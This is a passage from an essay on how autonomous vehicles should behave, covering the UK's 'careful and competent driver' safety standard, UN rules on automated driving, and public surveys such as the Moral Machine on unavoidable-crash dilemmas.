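They accept some mismatch only under certain conditions. They compare the problem to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the drops short and the ground soft. The remaining risk is acceptable only if it is limited, if it can be justified to the people who bear it, and if people can revise the judgement later. For an AV that passes cyclists slightly too closely, the limit has to account for how small risks add up across a fleet. The justification has to explain why cyclists should bear a risk for a journey that benefits somebody else. Revision may be easier than with human drivers, since a company can change its software, while a driver's habits may last for decades.

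Their argument also undermines similarity to humans as a measure of success. One car could agree with good drivers 999 of the 1,000 times it passes a cyclist, and hit the cyclist the other time. Another could disagree with them half the time because it leaves more room. The first car is obviously worse, even though it matches good drivers more often.

Deciding which mismatches are acceptable requires some of the values that van Lier and colleagues say nobody can fully specify. They could reply that people often agree that a particular harm is intolerable, as with a playground built over concrete, even when they don't agree on a complete ranking of values. This is a good answer for serious injuries, but it helps much less when weighing a cyclist's unease against thirty seconds of a passenger's time, where reasonable people may disagree about whether there is any misalignment to tolerate.

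### Which premises evidence could settle

Several of the disputed premises can be tested empirically. One is whether time pressure changes drivers' judgements or only makes them press the wrong key, which Sütfeld and colleagues could not determine from their data. Researchers could let drivers decide under time pressure, replay the scene later and ask whether they stand by the choice. To test the acceptance premise, they could show people the same manoeuvre and vary only whether a human or a computer is driving. To test predictability, they could compare how well pedestrians anticipate a car that drives like a human and one that drives differently but consistently.

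No experiment could show that an AV ought to do what drivers do, or who may accept a risk on a cyclist's behalf, but results could change how useful the moral premise is. If trustworthy drivers disagreed widely after reflection, "do what a trustworthy driver would do" would not determine a policy. If they agreed, a manufacturer that programmed its AVs to do something else would owe the public an explanation.

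## Which drivers count as trustworthy

British law has a standard for drivers whom others can reasonably trust. According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026), "careful and competent" is the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies the same benchmark to software. It requires ministers to write a Statement of Safety Principles that aims to make authorised AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer than they would be without AVs.

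The Department for Transport published a draft statement of safety principles in June 2026 in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The transport secretary will have to take the final statement into account when deciding whether a car may drive itself on public roads, and will have to report every year on how well the self-driving fleet meets it. The minister Simon Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the consultation would stay open until September 2026. The wording may still change, as the government plans to ask Parliament to approve the statement in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

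### Careful drivers and average drivers

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards for AVs: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an at-fault crash, or safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted AVs to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and in 2022 the commissions recommended that ministers set the standard.

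The department rejects the average driver as the standard because the average includes people who are drunk, impaired or distracted, and competent drivers who don't always take care. Suppose that over some period 90 of every 100 drivers are sober and attentive and have one crash each, while the other ten drink or text at the wheel and have ten each. The average is 1.9 crashes per driver, so an AV that only matched it would crash nearly twice as often as a sober, attentive driver. Those 90 drivers are also better than the average, so "careful and competent" can be a higher standard than the average driver and still describe most drivers.

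Some people still think the standard is too low. The department received 80 responses to a call for evidence in 2025, 65 of them from organisations but none from a disability group. Its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), includes the criticism that a human benchmark could lock in an unambitious target. Several respondents said the public expects far more of AVs than of human drivers, and compared AVs to trains and aircraft.

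The department gives several reasons for not setting a standard higher than "careful and competent". Nobody has defined a higher one, and many of the behaviours respondents suggested for it were ones they also suggested for "careful and competent". A stricter British rule would also go beyond the international one, which could delay AVs that might save lives. One respondent worried that human drivers would become more aggressive around an AV that seemed too cautious.

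The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because the department concedes that the responses produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. The worry about delay is more serious, but it concerns how soon the public gets the benefits of AVs, not how a trustworthy driver behaves.

### From five themes to ten principles

The draft describes behaviour instead of giving a definition. Officials found five themes in what respondents and members of the public said about good driving: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. They turned these into principles and added some that apply only to AVs, such as operating only within the vehicle's design limits, for a total of ten. Most of the ten would be familiar to driving instructors.

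The department decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. There are too few AVs in Britain to provide the data, and crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether a car should be on the road. The department expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, AVs as a whole will be as safe as such drivers. This is plausible but not guaranteed. In the same paper, the department warns that AVs may "introduce different risks". A car could signal early, keep its distance and pass every behavioural test, yet fail to recognise an unusual object that any human would see. Crash-rate comparisons can reveal such failures, but only once many AVs are on the road.

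Principle 10 comes closest to defining which drivers count as trustworthy. Under it, anyone who assesses an AV by comparing it with human drivers, or by using data from them, should use data that comes from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also adequately represent British drivers who follow traffic rules and are neither impaired nor distracted. By contrast, the newer NAVSIM scoring excuses rule-breaking when the recorded human driver broke the same rule.

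This filter removes bad drivers but doesn't select especially good ones. A sober, attentive driver who obeys every sign may still follow a cyclist too closely or never let anyone out of a side road. The draft also leaves open whether a lapse disqualifies the driver or only the trip on which it happened. Excluding everyone who ever breaks a speed limit might leave a small and unusual group, whereas excluding only those trips would leave ordinary people at their best. That fits the idea of copying what drivers do when they live up to their role.

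### What the public thinks a careful driver is

The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops that the consultancies DG Cities and Reed Mobility ran for the government with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The consultancies met drivers and non-drivers separately. Participants heard from an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed driving scenarios. The researchers acknowledge that the participants were not a representative sample of the country.

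Most of the drivers thought most people in Britain drive carefully and competently. None of the non-drivers in Leicester thought so, and they described impatient drivers and frequent crashes. Casualty figures mainly reinforced what people already believed. Those who thought well of drivers found the number of deaths and serious injuries proportionate to how much people drive, while those who thought badly of them found it high.

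The share of participants who said that "careful and competent" was a reasonable benchmark for AVs rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards, while the share who were unsure fell from 45% to 17%. However, people accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it meant a higher standard than average driving. The organisers had shown them a graph of driving quality that ran from dangerous to careful and competent, and the report calls the top end the "golden standard". It recommends criteria that equate the benchmark with the very best drivers.

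The draft's standard may be much lower than "the very best" drivers. In the invented example, sober and attentive drivers make up nine in ten drivers on the road, and they can't all be among the very best. The 73% therefore approved of a more demanding standard than Principle 10 requires, so their approval gives the draft only limited support.

A separate survey, DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, suggests that people want AVs to be safer than a careful human driver before they will use them. 37% of respondents were willing to use an AV that was as safe as a competent and careful driver, rising to 57% if it was slightly safer and about three in four if it was much safer. These results don't contradict those of the workshops, because survey respondents said whether they would use an AV, while workshop participants judged whether the benchmark was reasonable.

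Participants found it easy to describe good driving. Drivers and non-drivers both wanted someone who anticipates hazards, follows the rules and considers other people. Some drivers in Leicester proposed adding "considerate" to the "careful and competent" standard. Others asked for common sense or intuition, which the researchers admit will be hard to put into a regulation. When the organisers described road incidents, participants rarely accepted an excuse. They said a careful and competent driver would have avoided the incidents, which implies that such a driver hardly ever crashes, whatever other road users do.

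The groups disagreed more when they described how an AV should behave. Drivers in Norfolk wanted it to cross road markings when a safe manoeuvre required it, and not to frustrate others by being too cautious. Non-drivers there wanted it to follow the Highway Code strictly, except to avoid an accident. Non-drivers in Stirling wanted AVs to go slower than human drivers do. These are partly disagreements about who should bear risk and delay, because a slow AV holds up the drivers behind it but gives pedestrians more time to get out of its way.

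### Examiners, manufacturers and the UN standard

Another way to define a trustworthy driver is to use real drivers as the standard. According to the Department for Transport, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. RDW is considering this definition for assessing automated lane-keeping systems. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, at first to assess AVs for commercial pilots. One workshop participant, a driving instructor for 22 years, thought an AV should match an experienced instructor, and others liked the idea of using the advanced driving test.

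Examiners can judge driving without a formula, but a driving test mostly measures skill and obedience to the rules. Two candidates might pass easily and still differ in how long they would wait behind a cyclist when nobody was marking them. An examiner also sees one car for a short time, and is unlikely to notice a small risk that matters only because a whole fleet repeats it.

Manufacturers have more say internationally. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards voted in June 2026 for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The regulation requires an automated driving system to be, "as a general concept", at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show this with a safety case,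 a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by passing fixed tests.

The regulation is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries party to the underlying agreement six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted then, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

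Officials are still drafting guidance on what "competent and careful driver" means. In May 2026 the UK proposed that each manufacturer should explain how it determines and applies the concept, as recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer might use a reference driver, such as a computer model of how an attentive person would react, or a list of behaviours. A later draft of that document adds that no approach is presumed better than another and that manufacturers may combine them. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which would be after the regulation is due to take effect.

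This flexibility makes sense because the technology differs so much between companies. But two companies could both claim to match a careful driver while modelling different drivers. One might model someone who brakes as soon as a pedestrian turns towards the road, and the other someone who waits until the pedestrian steps off the kerb. An authority still has to accept each safety case. The workshop participants would probably want that authority to question the choice of driver as well as the evidence, since they firmly opposed letting manufacturers set their own standards. When asked what they would trust most as proof of safety, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and only 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

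### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

Instead of searching for a model driver, a manufacturer could let each car copy its owner. This would respect differences between people, but the limited evidence suggests that customers may not want it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan gave more than 400 drivers a personality test, Michigan Public reports. The test measured extroversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. Each driver then watched four simulated drives from the front seat of an AV, with differences in the weather and in how aggressively the car drove, and rated the car's apparent personality and how safe it seemed. They rated cars safest when the cars came across as agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable, even when they didn't have those traits themselves. X. Jessie Yang, one of the researchers, had not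 expected this. Her colleague Lionel Robert thinks it makes design easier, because manufacturers can aim for one kind of car instead of adapting each car to its owner.

The result counts against matching a car's personality to its owner's, though it doesn't quite show that people dislike their own way of driving. A personality test doesn't measure how someone drives, and a disagreeable person may be very patient at the wheel. Participants also judged a car's character and its safety from the same short video. If a frightening drive led someone to rate the car as unsafe and its character as unstable, the two ratings measure nearly the same thing. Finally, the participants sat inside the car. People on a crossing might agree that a considerate car is best, but the experiment didn't include them.

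A Chinese experiment looked at moral outlook instead of personality. *Research on the influence and mechanism of human–vehicle moral matching on trust* (2023) used a questionnaire to divide 200 people into utilitarians and deontologists. Each person watched a video of an AV facing a trolley problem. In one video, the car changed course and hit one person to save five, which the researchers called utilitarian. In the other, it stayed on course and hit the five, which they called deontological. Participants then rated their trust in AVs from 1 to 5.

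| Participants | Utilitarian car | Deontological car |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3.36 | 3.80 |
| Deontological | 3.08 | 2.99 |

Utilitarians trusted the deontological car more than the utilitarian one, and deontologists trusted the two about equally, so people did not trust a car more for sharing their morals. The researchers explain this by selfishness, suggesting that people who pursue their own advantage like to deal with partners who keep to the rules.

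That explanation depends on an unusual idea of utilitarianism. The paper describes the core of utilitarianism as the view that human nature is selfish and morality is a means to profit, whereas utilitarians normally count everyone's welfare equally. To confirm which group people belonged to, the researchers asked them whether they would secretly report a friend's mistake at work to beat the friend in an election, and counted reporting as the utilitarian choice. A utilitarian in the usual sense would want to know who would do the job better and how much the friend would suffer, so the "utilitarian" group may have consisted of people willing to put themselves first.

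The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The researchers say they chose people who scored high on one moral scale and low on the other, which should produce a strong negative correlation between the two scores, but they report a positive correlation of 0.42. The group sizes in the text don't match those in the table. The researchers also write that trust was highest when both the person and the car were utilitarian, which is inconsistent with the averages. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that mismatched morals increase trust, but it also doesn't support the simpler assumption that people trust a car more when it shares their morals.

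Even good evidence about passengers' preferences would not be enough to decide which driver the car should copy, because the car also affects people outside it. This is a reason to want a public standard, and the British draft is at least an attempt to set one that covers everyone on the road.

### What the standard leaves open between people

Two of the draft principles concern how AVs should treat different people. Under Principle 6, AVs should improve road safety for all. This includes seeking to minimise risk to occupants and other road users and avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under Principle 7, AVs should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision, and be considerate around pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, children, older adults and disabled people.

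These principles rule out a car that protects its passengers and ignores everyone else. They are less helpful for choosing between cars that all make the roads safer. Suppose that human drivers in a hypothetical city cause 100 serious injuries a year, and that any one of three AV fleets could replace them.

| | People in vehicles | People outside vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 40 | 100 |
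| Fleet A | 10 | 42 | 52 |
| Fleet B | 20 | 35 | 55 |
| Fleet C | 40 | 20 | 60 |

Fleet A has the fewest injuries, but two more people outside vehicles are hurt than before. It complies only if this 5% rise is not "disproportionate". In explaining the principle, the department writes that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would rule out fleet A, but the principle itself is worded more loosely and might allow it. Fleet B makes everyone safer and has fewer injuries than fleet C, but fleet C protects pedestrians and cyclists far better. Someone who reads "particularly those most at risk" as giving them priority would choose C, while someone who reads it as a reminder to take care around them could choose B.

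The same gap appears on a single road. An AV could count as considerate whether it waits behind a cyclist until the oncoming car has gone or passes with a metre to spare. None of the ten principles mentions the passenger's time, so they provide no guidance on how long a considerate car should wait. They also give no way to compare a small risk to a cyclist with a smaller one to three people in an oncoming car. An engineer would have to get the weights for a cost function from somewhere else.

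For crashes, Principle 6 adds only that when risks occur the car should seek to minimise the potential for harm. Taken literally, this would steer the car towards Goodall's motorcyclist with the helmet. Principle 7 raises a different problem because its list includes children and older adults, and the draft doesn't distinguish taking extra care around vulnerable people from ranking them in a crash. Few people would object to a car that slows down near a school, but a planner that gave a child's injury more weight than an adult's when it could not avoid hitting one of them would be choosing by age, which Lütge rules out.

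The workshops didn't resolve this either. Drivers in Leicester said a careful and competent AV would need to "manage moral decisions", cope with potholes and keep the vehicle well maintained. The report doesn't record which decisions they had in mind or how they wanted the car to make them.

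## Surveys of choices in unavoidable crashes

Participants in the British workshops expected an AV to manage moral decisions but did not specify how. Psychologists have asked the public about this directly, usually with a forced-choice survey. The respondent reads about an unavoidable crash and must choose between two possible outcomes.

### From choices to weights

A person's answer to a single dilemma is hard to interpret. Someone who saves a girl crossing on a green light and lets the car hit an old man crossing on red may care about her age or about the light, or may want the car to keep going straight. Researchers therefore vary these details at random across many dilemmas and compare how often people save the young and the old overall.

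In a hypothetical survey, a car with failed brakes will kill either a child or an older adult. Only one of them is crossing legally, and only one is in the car's path, so the car must swerve to save that person. The versions of the question differ in who is crossing legally and who is in the path, and a hundred people answer each version.

| Who crosses legally | Who is in the car's path | Save the child | Save the adult |
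|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Child | 85 | 15 |
| Child | Adult | 91 | 9 |
| Adult | Child | 55 | 45 |
| Adult | Adult | 65 | 35 |

Across all 400 answers, people save the child 296 times (74%) and the adult 104 times (26%). The difference, 0.48, is the estimated effect of age. People save whoever is crossing legally 256 times (64%) and whoever is crossing illegally 144 times (36%), so the estimated effect of lawfulness is 0.28. They keep the car on course 216 times (54%), which gives not swerving a small effect of 0.08. Statisticians call each of these effects an average marginal component effect.

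Such numbers are poorly suited to direct use in a cost function because they are averages over the situations the researchers chose to show. In the table, the effect of age is 0.76 when the child crosses legally and 0.20 when the adult does. The numbers also reflect how many people lean one way, not how strongly each person leans. A planner needs to know how much extra danger to an adult is acceptable to make a child safer. An effect of 0.48 does not provide that information, and nobody in the example answered that question.

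### Approving of a car without wanting to buy it

Researchers can better estimate how people weigh passengers' lives against pedestrians' by varying the number of lives on each side and seeing when choices switch. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, did this in one of six online surveys of US residents. Only 23% of respondents approved of killing the car's passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved. In a separate survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

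Those 182 people also rated how cars ought to be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer was 85. They were less sure that manufacturers would program cars to minimise casualties, with a median of 70.

People were less willing to buy a car that would sacrifice its passengers than to approve of it. In another survey, 259 people imagined riding with somebody else, such as a family member, and rated how likely they were to buy a car that protects its passengers and one that minimises casualties. On a scale up to 100, the medians were 50 for the first and 19 for the second, although participants still rated the sacrifice as moral. Another 267 people divided 100 points between several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill the car's own passenger to save ten pedestrians received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in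 other people's cars, and 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person is tempted to leave it to others. Governments often solve such problems by requiring people to cooperate, as with vaccination before school, but the respondents disliked that solution for AVs. Even when the software would save ten people, average support for enforcing the sacrifice by law stayed below the middle of the scale. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying an AV was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that requiring cars to minimise casualties might lead to more deaths overall by delaying the switch to safer vehicles.

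I doubt that the purchase ratings can support such a large conclusion. Respondents rated a product that did not exist, just after imagining its software killing them and perhaps a relative. A real buyer would weigh a tiny chance of being sacrificed against a much larger reduction in the chance of any crash. In Krügel and Uhl's German survey, where the choice was about shifting risk rather than certain death, people accepted some extra danger to themselves as passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that early opinion on a new public issue may not last.

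The market has also turned out differently. David Twohig, a former Waymo director, expects only companies to own AVs in the near future because the cars cost too much for private buyers, according to Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026). If he is right, fleet operators will choose the software and the public will decide only whether to ride. Passengers could still avoid a company whose cars they thought would sacrifice them, but they would be choosing a ride rather than buying a family car.

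### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports results from the best-known forced-choice survey, a website that its designers describe as a "serious game". The website collected 39.61 million decisions from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. In one example, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

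Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. One was entirely random, and the other twelve included two each on gender, age, fitness, social status, the number of lives, and humans against pets. In each of these twelve, the software also randomised who would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible combinations, far too many for an ordinary survey, so the researchers wanted a large number of visitors.

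The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The effect of age was 0.49, which corresponds to saving the young in about three in four dilemmas that set a young group against an old one. People also saved those who crossed legally more often than those who didn't, and had weaker preferences for women, fit people and people of high status. They had little preference for keeping the car on course or for saving pedestrians over passengers. It is hard to imagine anyone proposing some of these results as policy. For example, people saved characters drawn as criminals less often than they saved dogs.

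Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Men and women, rich and poor, religious and secular people all leaned the same way on each attribute, differing only in how far. Countries varied more. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their results, and found three clusters:

- A Western cluster includes North America and many European countries.
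- An Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for the young is much weaker than elsewhere.
- A Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. It has a stronger preference for the young, for women and for fit people, and a weaker one for humans over pets.

The preference for sparing people who cross legally was about equally strong in all three groups of countries, but within each group it varied with national institutions. Respondents in poorer countries with a weaker rule of law were more forgiving of jaywalkers. Those in countries with greater economic inequality discriminated more by social status. This is a problem for using national averages as national policies, because a preference for executives over homeless people that grows with inequality looks more like a symptom of that inequality than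 a considered view of how cars should behave.

The clusters may also look further apart than they are. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine effects to count equally, so small differences on a weak preference mattered as much as large ones on a strong preference. The countries mostly disagree about how much an attribute should count, rather than which side it favours.

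The sample is very large but not random. People took part because they had heard about the website and found it interesting, and the researchers say they are probably close to the "internet-connected, tech-savvy" public likely to adopt AVs early. More answers from the same kind of visitor make the estimates more precise but not more representative. The game also specified with certainty who everyone was and who would die, information no real car could have.

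### When people may refuse to choose

Visitors to the Moral Machine website who thought a car should ignore gender had no way to say so. They could only choose at random or on the basis of some other factor. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that the lack of an option to treat people equally had produced much of the apparent preference for unequal treatment.

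Researchers recruited American and British samples that roughly matched the two countries' populations. They randomly assigned 1,129 people to a forced choice between saving one group or another, and 1,223 to a version that also let them choose to treat both groups equally. In the forced choice, 87.7% saved women over men. With the extra option, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally, and about 80% chose equal treatment for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer for all eight attributes in the study except the number of lives, where the most common answer was to save more people.

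The 87.7% illustrates the earlier warning that the number of people who lean one way doesn't show how strongly they lean. In the Moral Machine, where gender competed with several other attributes, the preference for women was weak. Bigman and Gray made gender the only difference between the victims, so even a very slight leaning could determine the answer. Nearly everyone in the other group dropped the preference when they had the option.

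They also argue that if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars. In a further study of 993 people, nine in ten preferred a car that decides only by features of the situation, such as the number of lives at stake, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

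The Moral Machine's designers published a reply to Bigman and Gray with a fair complaint about wording. The options were to kill children and save elderly people, to kill elderly people and save children, or to treat their lives equally. Only the last, which was the most popular, omitted the word "kill", though it could equally have read "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. Taking 27 points off the original 80% would still leave a majority in favour of ignoring age.

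The designers also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who, after their 13 dilemmas, had adjusted sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The middle of each slider meant equal treatment. This was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most people moved towards saving the young. However, the sliders started at an estimate based on each visitor's earlier forced choices, so visitors who wanted equal treatment often had to move them to the middle.

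People surveyed by either method don't want cars to decide by gender, fitness or status, but the two methods give opposite results on age. Whether cars should favour people who obey the law is also unsettled, since only 53.1% of people in the study with neutral wording wanted this. I would trust the results on gender and status more than any number for children, because both methods produced them.

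Equal treatment still doesn't determine which way a car should steer. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics don't influence the decision. Suppose a woman is in the car's path and the only way to save her is to swerve into a man. An impartial car could pick at random, alternate between staying and swerving from one crash to the next, or always stay on course, which would kill the woman but not because of her sex.

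Paulo and colleagues gave people dilemmas about age, gender and status, and offered each of these rules in turn as an alternative to choosing which person to save. People mainly preferred impartiality, and found staying on course the most attractive way to achieve it. But if a mother and child are both in the car's path and swerving could save either one, staying on course kills both, so the rule needs an exception for avoidable deaths.

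Other evidence favours choosing at random. In *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rafiee gave Australians six dilemmas, along with the legal position in each. One possible answer was a system that would pick at random among all the justifiable outcomes, and it was the most popular choice in five of the six. However, the paper does not report the number of respondents or the percentages, and limiting the system to "justified" outcomes probably made it sound better than a coin toss. The result is therefore too weak to overturn the preference for staying on course.

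In the exceptional case in Rafiee's survey, a pallet falls from a truck, and the car can hit it, killing the passenger, swerve into a motorcyclist without a helmet, killing him, or swerve into a fully equipped motorcyclist, who will be badly injured but live. Most respondents chose the last option. Goodall had used a similar case to show that minimising harm can seem unfair, because it punishes the careful rider. These respondents apparently accepted the unfairness when it meant that nobody died.

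### The German rule

The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving had already declared "any distinction between individuals based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution, impermissible in unavoidable accidents, according to iMOVE Australia. Engineering News' *What’s right and what’s wrong in a world where machines drive us* reports that general programming to reduce the number of injuries could still be justifiable under the rule.

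Awad and colleagues compare the German rules with their own survey results. Both put human life above that of animals. The commission allows but does not require AVs to save more people, which the public strongly prefers. The rules and the results conflict over children, and Awad and colleagues predict a strong backlash the first time an AV sacrifices a child. A government that adopts the German rule should therefore be ready to explain it.

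Bigman and Gray's results make the conflict look smaller. If most people choose to ignore age when they can, the German rule may be close to what the public would want as a general policy. The backlash could still come, because people who support the rule in a survey could be outraged by a photograph of a dead child. Neither survey measured how people would react to an actual crash.

The rule also poses a difficulty because an older person is more likely to die than a younger one when hit at the same speed. A car designed to reduce deaths as accurately as possible would therefore steer towards the younger person. This is the reverse of what the Moral Machine's visitors wanted, and it distinguishes between people by physical constitution. Geisslinger and colleagues avoid this by leaving age out of their harm estimate, which makes the estimate less accurate. Distinguishing between a pedestrian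 and somebody inside a car seems easier to defend, because it depends on where people are rather than who they are.

Another German principle is that those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved. Rafiee's Australian respondents tended to agree. In one case, the brakes fail on a mountain road and the car must either go over a cliff with its passenger or hit a bystander. In another, the car can hit five people who are crossing illegally or swerve into one innocent cyclist. Excluding the random option, respondents preferred to spare the bystander and the cyclist. Sparing the cyclist conflicts with the preference for saving more people, which was one of the Moral Machine's strongest results. However, Rafiee had just told respondents who was legally at fault, which may have encouraged them to decide on that basis.

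### What drivers give as their reasons

We can't tell from any of these surveys why people chose as they did. Somebody might save a child because she has more years to live, because she can't be blamed for running into the road, or because her parents would suffer so much. These reasons support different policies, as do the reasons of the three drivers who wait behind a cyclist.

In *Human Driver's Reasoning on Moral Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, Lee, Kang and Lee had 33 Koreans think aloud while they worked through dilemmas. The researchers based the scenarios on real crash data and interviews with drivers, so they included more detail from actual traffic than a choice between an executive and a dog. The researchers then sorted what participants said into three themes.

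Some participants reasoned from safety. They felt responsible for themselves and their passengers, and put them first. Others reasoned from justice and talked about keeping casualties low or about who was at fault. In the third theme, situational reasoning, people drew on both safety and justice and decided differently as the circumstances changed. Guilt strongly influenced situational reasoning.

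Responsibility and guilt both change when nobody is driving. A father at the wheel may think his first duty is to protect his children. A taxi company also has a duty to its passengers, but not a parent's duty, and it has a duty to the people its cars drive past. Guilt is even harder to transfer. A driver may refuse to swerve into a bystander because he couldn't live with having done it, but no one in an automated vehicle would have to live with it in the same way. A developer who copied the driver's choice without knowing the reason for it could be copying a choice he made to protect his conscience.

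Rhim, Lee and Lee (2020) compared interviews with 33 Koreans and 37 Canadians, chosen as examples of a collectivist and an individualist culture. They used k-means clustering to group people with similar answers and described three types: moral altruists, moral non-determinists and moral deontologists. They suggest that designers could use such patterns to adapt a car's moral behaviour to a culture.

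Seventy interviews can show that a way of reasoning exists, but they are too few to show how common it is in either country. Clustering will also divide almost any set of people into groups, whether or not the divisions are meaningful. Lee and colleagues' three themes don't match the three types neatly, though the two papers share authors and may share some of the Korean interviews. I would use this research to find reasons to include in a larger survey, but I would not yet program Korean and Canadian cars differently because of it.

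### A longer list of moral attributes

A survey can only measure the attributes its designers include. In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) criticize the Moral Machine's researchers for giving no clear basis for their list of attributes and not letting participants add to it. "Age" illustrates the problem because it can stand for several moral considerations.

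Gros and colleagues start from medical ethics, where doctors have long had to decide who gets scarce treatment. They ask what matters about the person at risk, the action and the car, and sort the answers into usefulness, fairness and cost. They translate a patient's need for treatment into the harm to a road user, the cost of treatment into delay and damage to the car, and a patient's responsibility for their own illness into a pedestrian's responsibility for stepping out without looking. This produces ten attributes, which they intend to combine the way a planner's cost function combines its terms.

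They then showed 100 people pairs of traffic scenarios, one where death was likely and an ordinary one where harm was unlikely. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how relevant each attribute was, explained their answers and could suggest attributes of their own. The table gives the average ratings.

| Attribute | Life-or-death scenarios | Ordinary scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
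| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Vulnerability | 3.55 | 3.27 |
| Responsibility for the danger | 3.11 | 2.89 |
| Fair innings (a claim to a certain length of life) | 3.08 | 2.59 |
| Whether the car acts legally | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Choosing by lottery | 2.39 | 2.03 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

When an attribute appeared in several scenarios, Gros and colleagues used its highest average to find out whether it was ever relevant. Social status was one of these attributes and still ranked last, which supports Bigman and Gray's findings over those from the Moral Machine's forced choices. The low score for a lottery fits poorly with Rafiee's results.

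The list also separates fair innings from vulnerability as reasons for saving a child, and participants rated both as somewhat relevant. The distinction matters for the German rule. A car can respond to vulnerability by slowing down near anyone who may not get out of the way in time, which need not delay anyone else by more than a few seconds. Fair innings, however, favors a child only by giving less weight to an older person's life.

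The biggest change between the two columns is in damage to the car, which people considered nearly as relevant as physical harm in ordinary driving but much less so when lives were at stake. Legality also mattered more in ordinary driving. Weights that a manufacturer derived only from fatal dilemmas would therefore suit ordinary driving poorly. However, participants may have rated damage highly in the ordinary scenarios because little else was at risk. One formula with fixed weights can produce the same pattern, since damage to the car would determine the choice only when nobody was likely to be hurt.

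About half of the participants thought the original list of attributes was complete. Gros and colleagues added energy efficiency and environmental harm, which includes harm to animals and property, at participants' suggestion. All participants were between 18 and 34, and they were probably students or staff, since the researchers recruited on campus. The researchers present the study as a test of their method and decline to say which attributes a legislator should keep. The ratings also aren't enough to use in practice, because an engineer can't work out from scores of 4.61 for harm and 1.99 for arrival time how many seconds of delay are worth a given reduction in risk.

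### Whether cars will face these choices

Many engineers think these surveys rest on a mistake. Twohig, the former Waymo director, says that journalists and philosophers discuss the trolley problem but engineers don't, because a self-driving car must never get into such a situation. He says the car is designed to avoid this and, unlike a human, never to react too late. Caradisiac, which is sceptical, reports that Volvo Autonomous Solutions takes a similar view.

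This is a sensible design goal. A car that slows down before a blind corner prevents the dilemma as well as the crash, and work on that will probably save more lives than work on choosing victims. But Twohig infers what will happen from what a car must do, and careful driving cannot rule out a brake failure or a pallet falling off the truck in front. Lee and colleagues' use of crash data also suggests that the scenarios have some connection to real roads, although the driver in a crash that looks like a dilemma afterwards may never have had time to choose.

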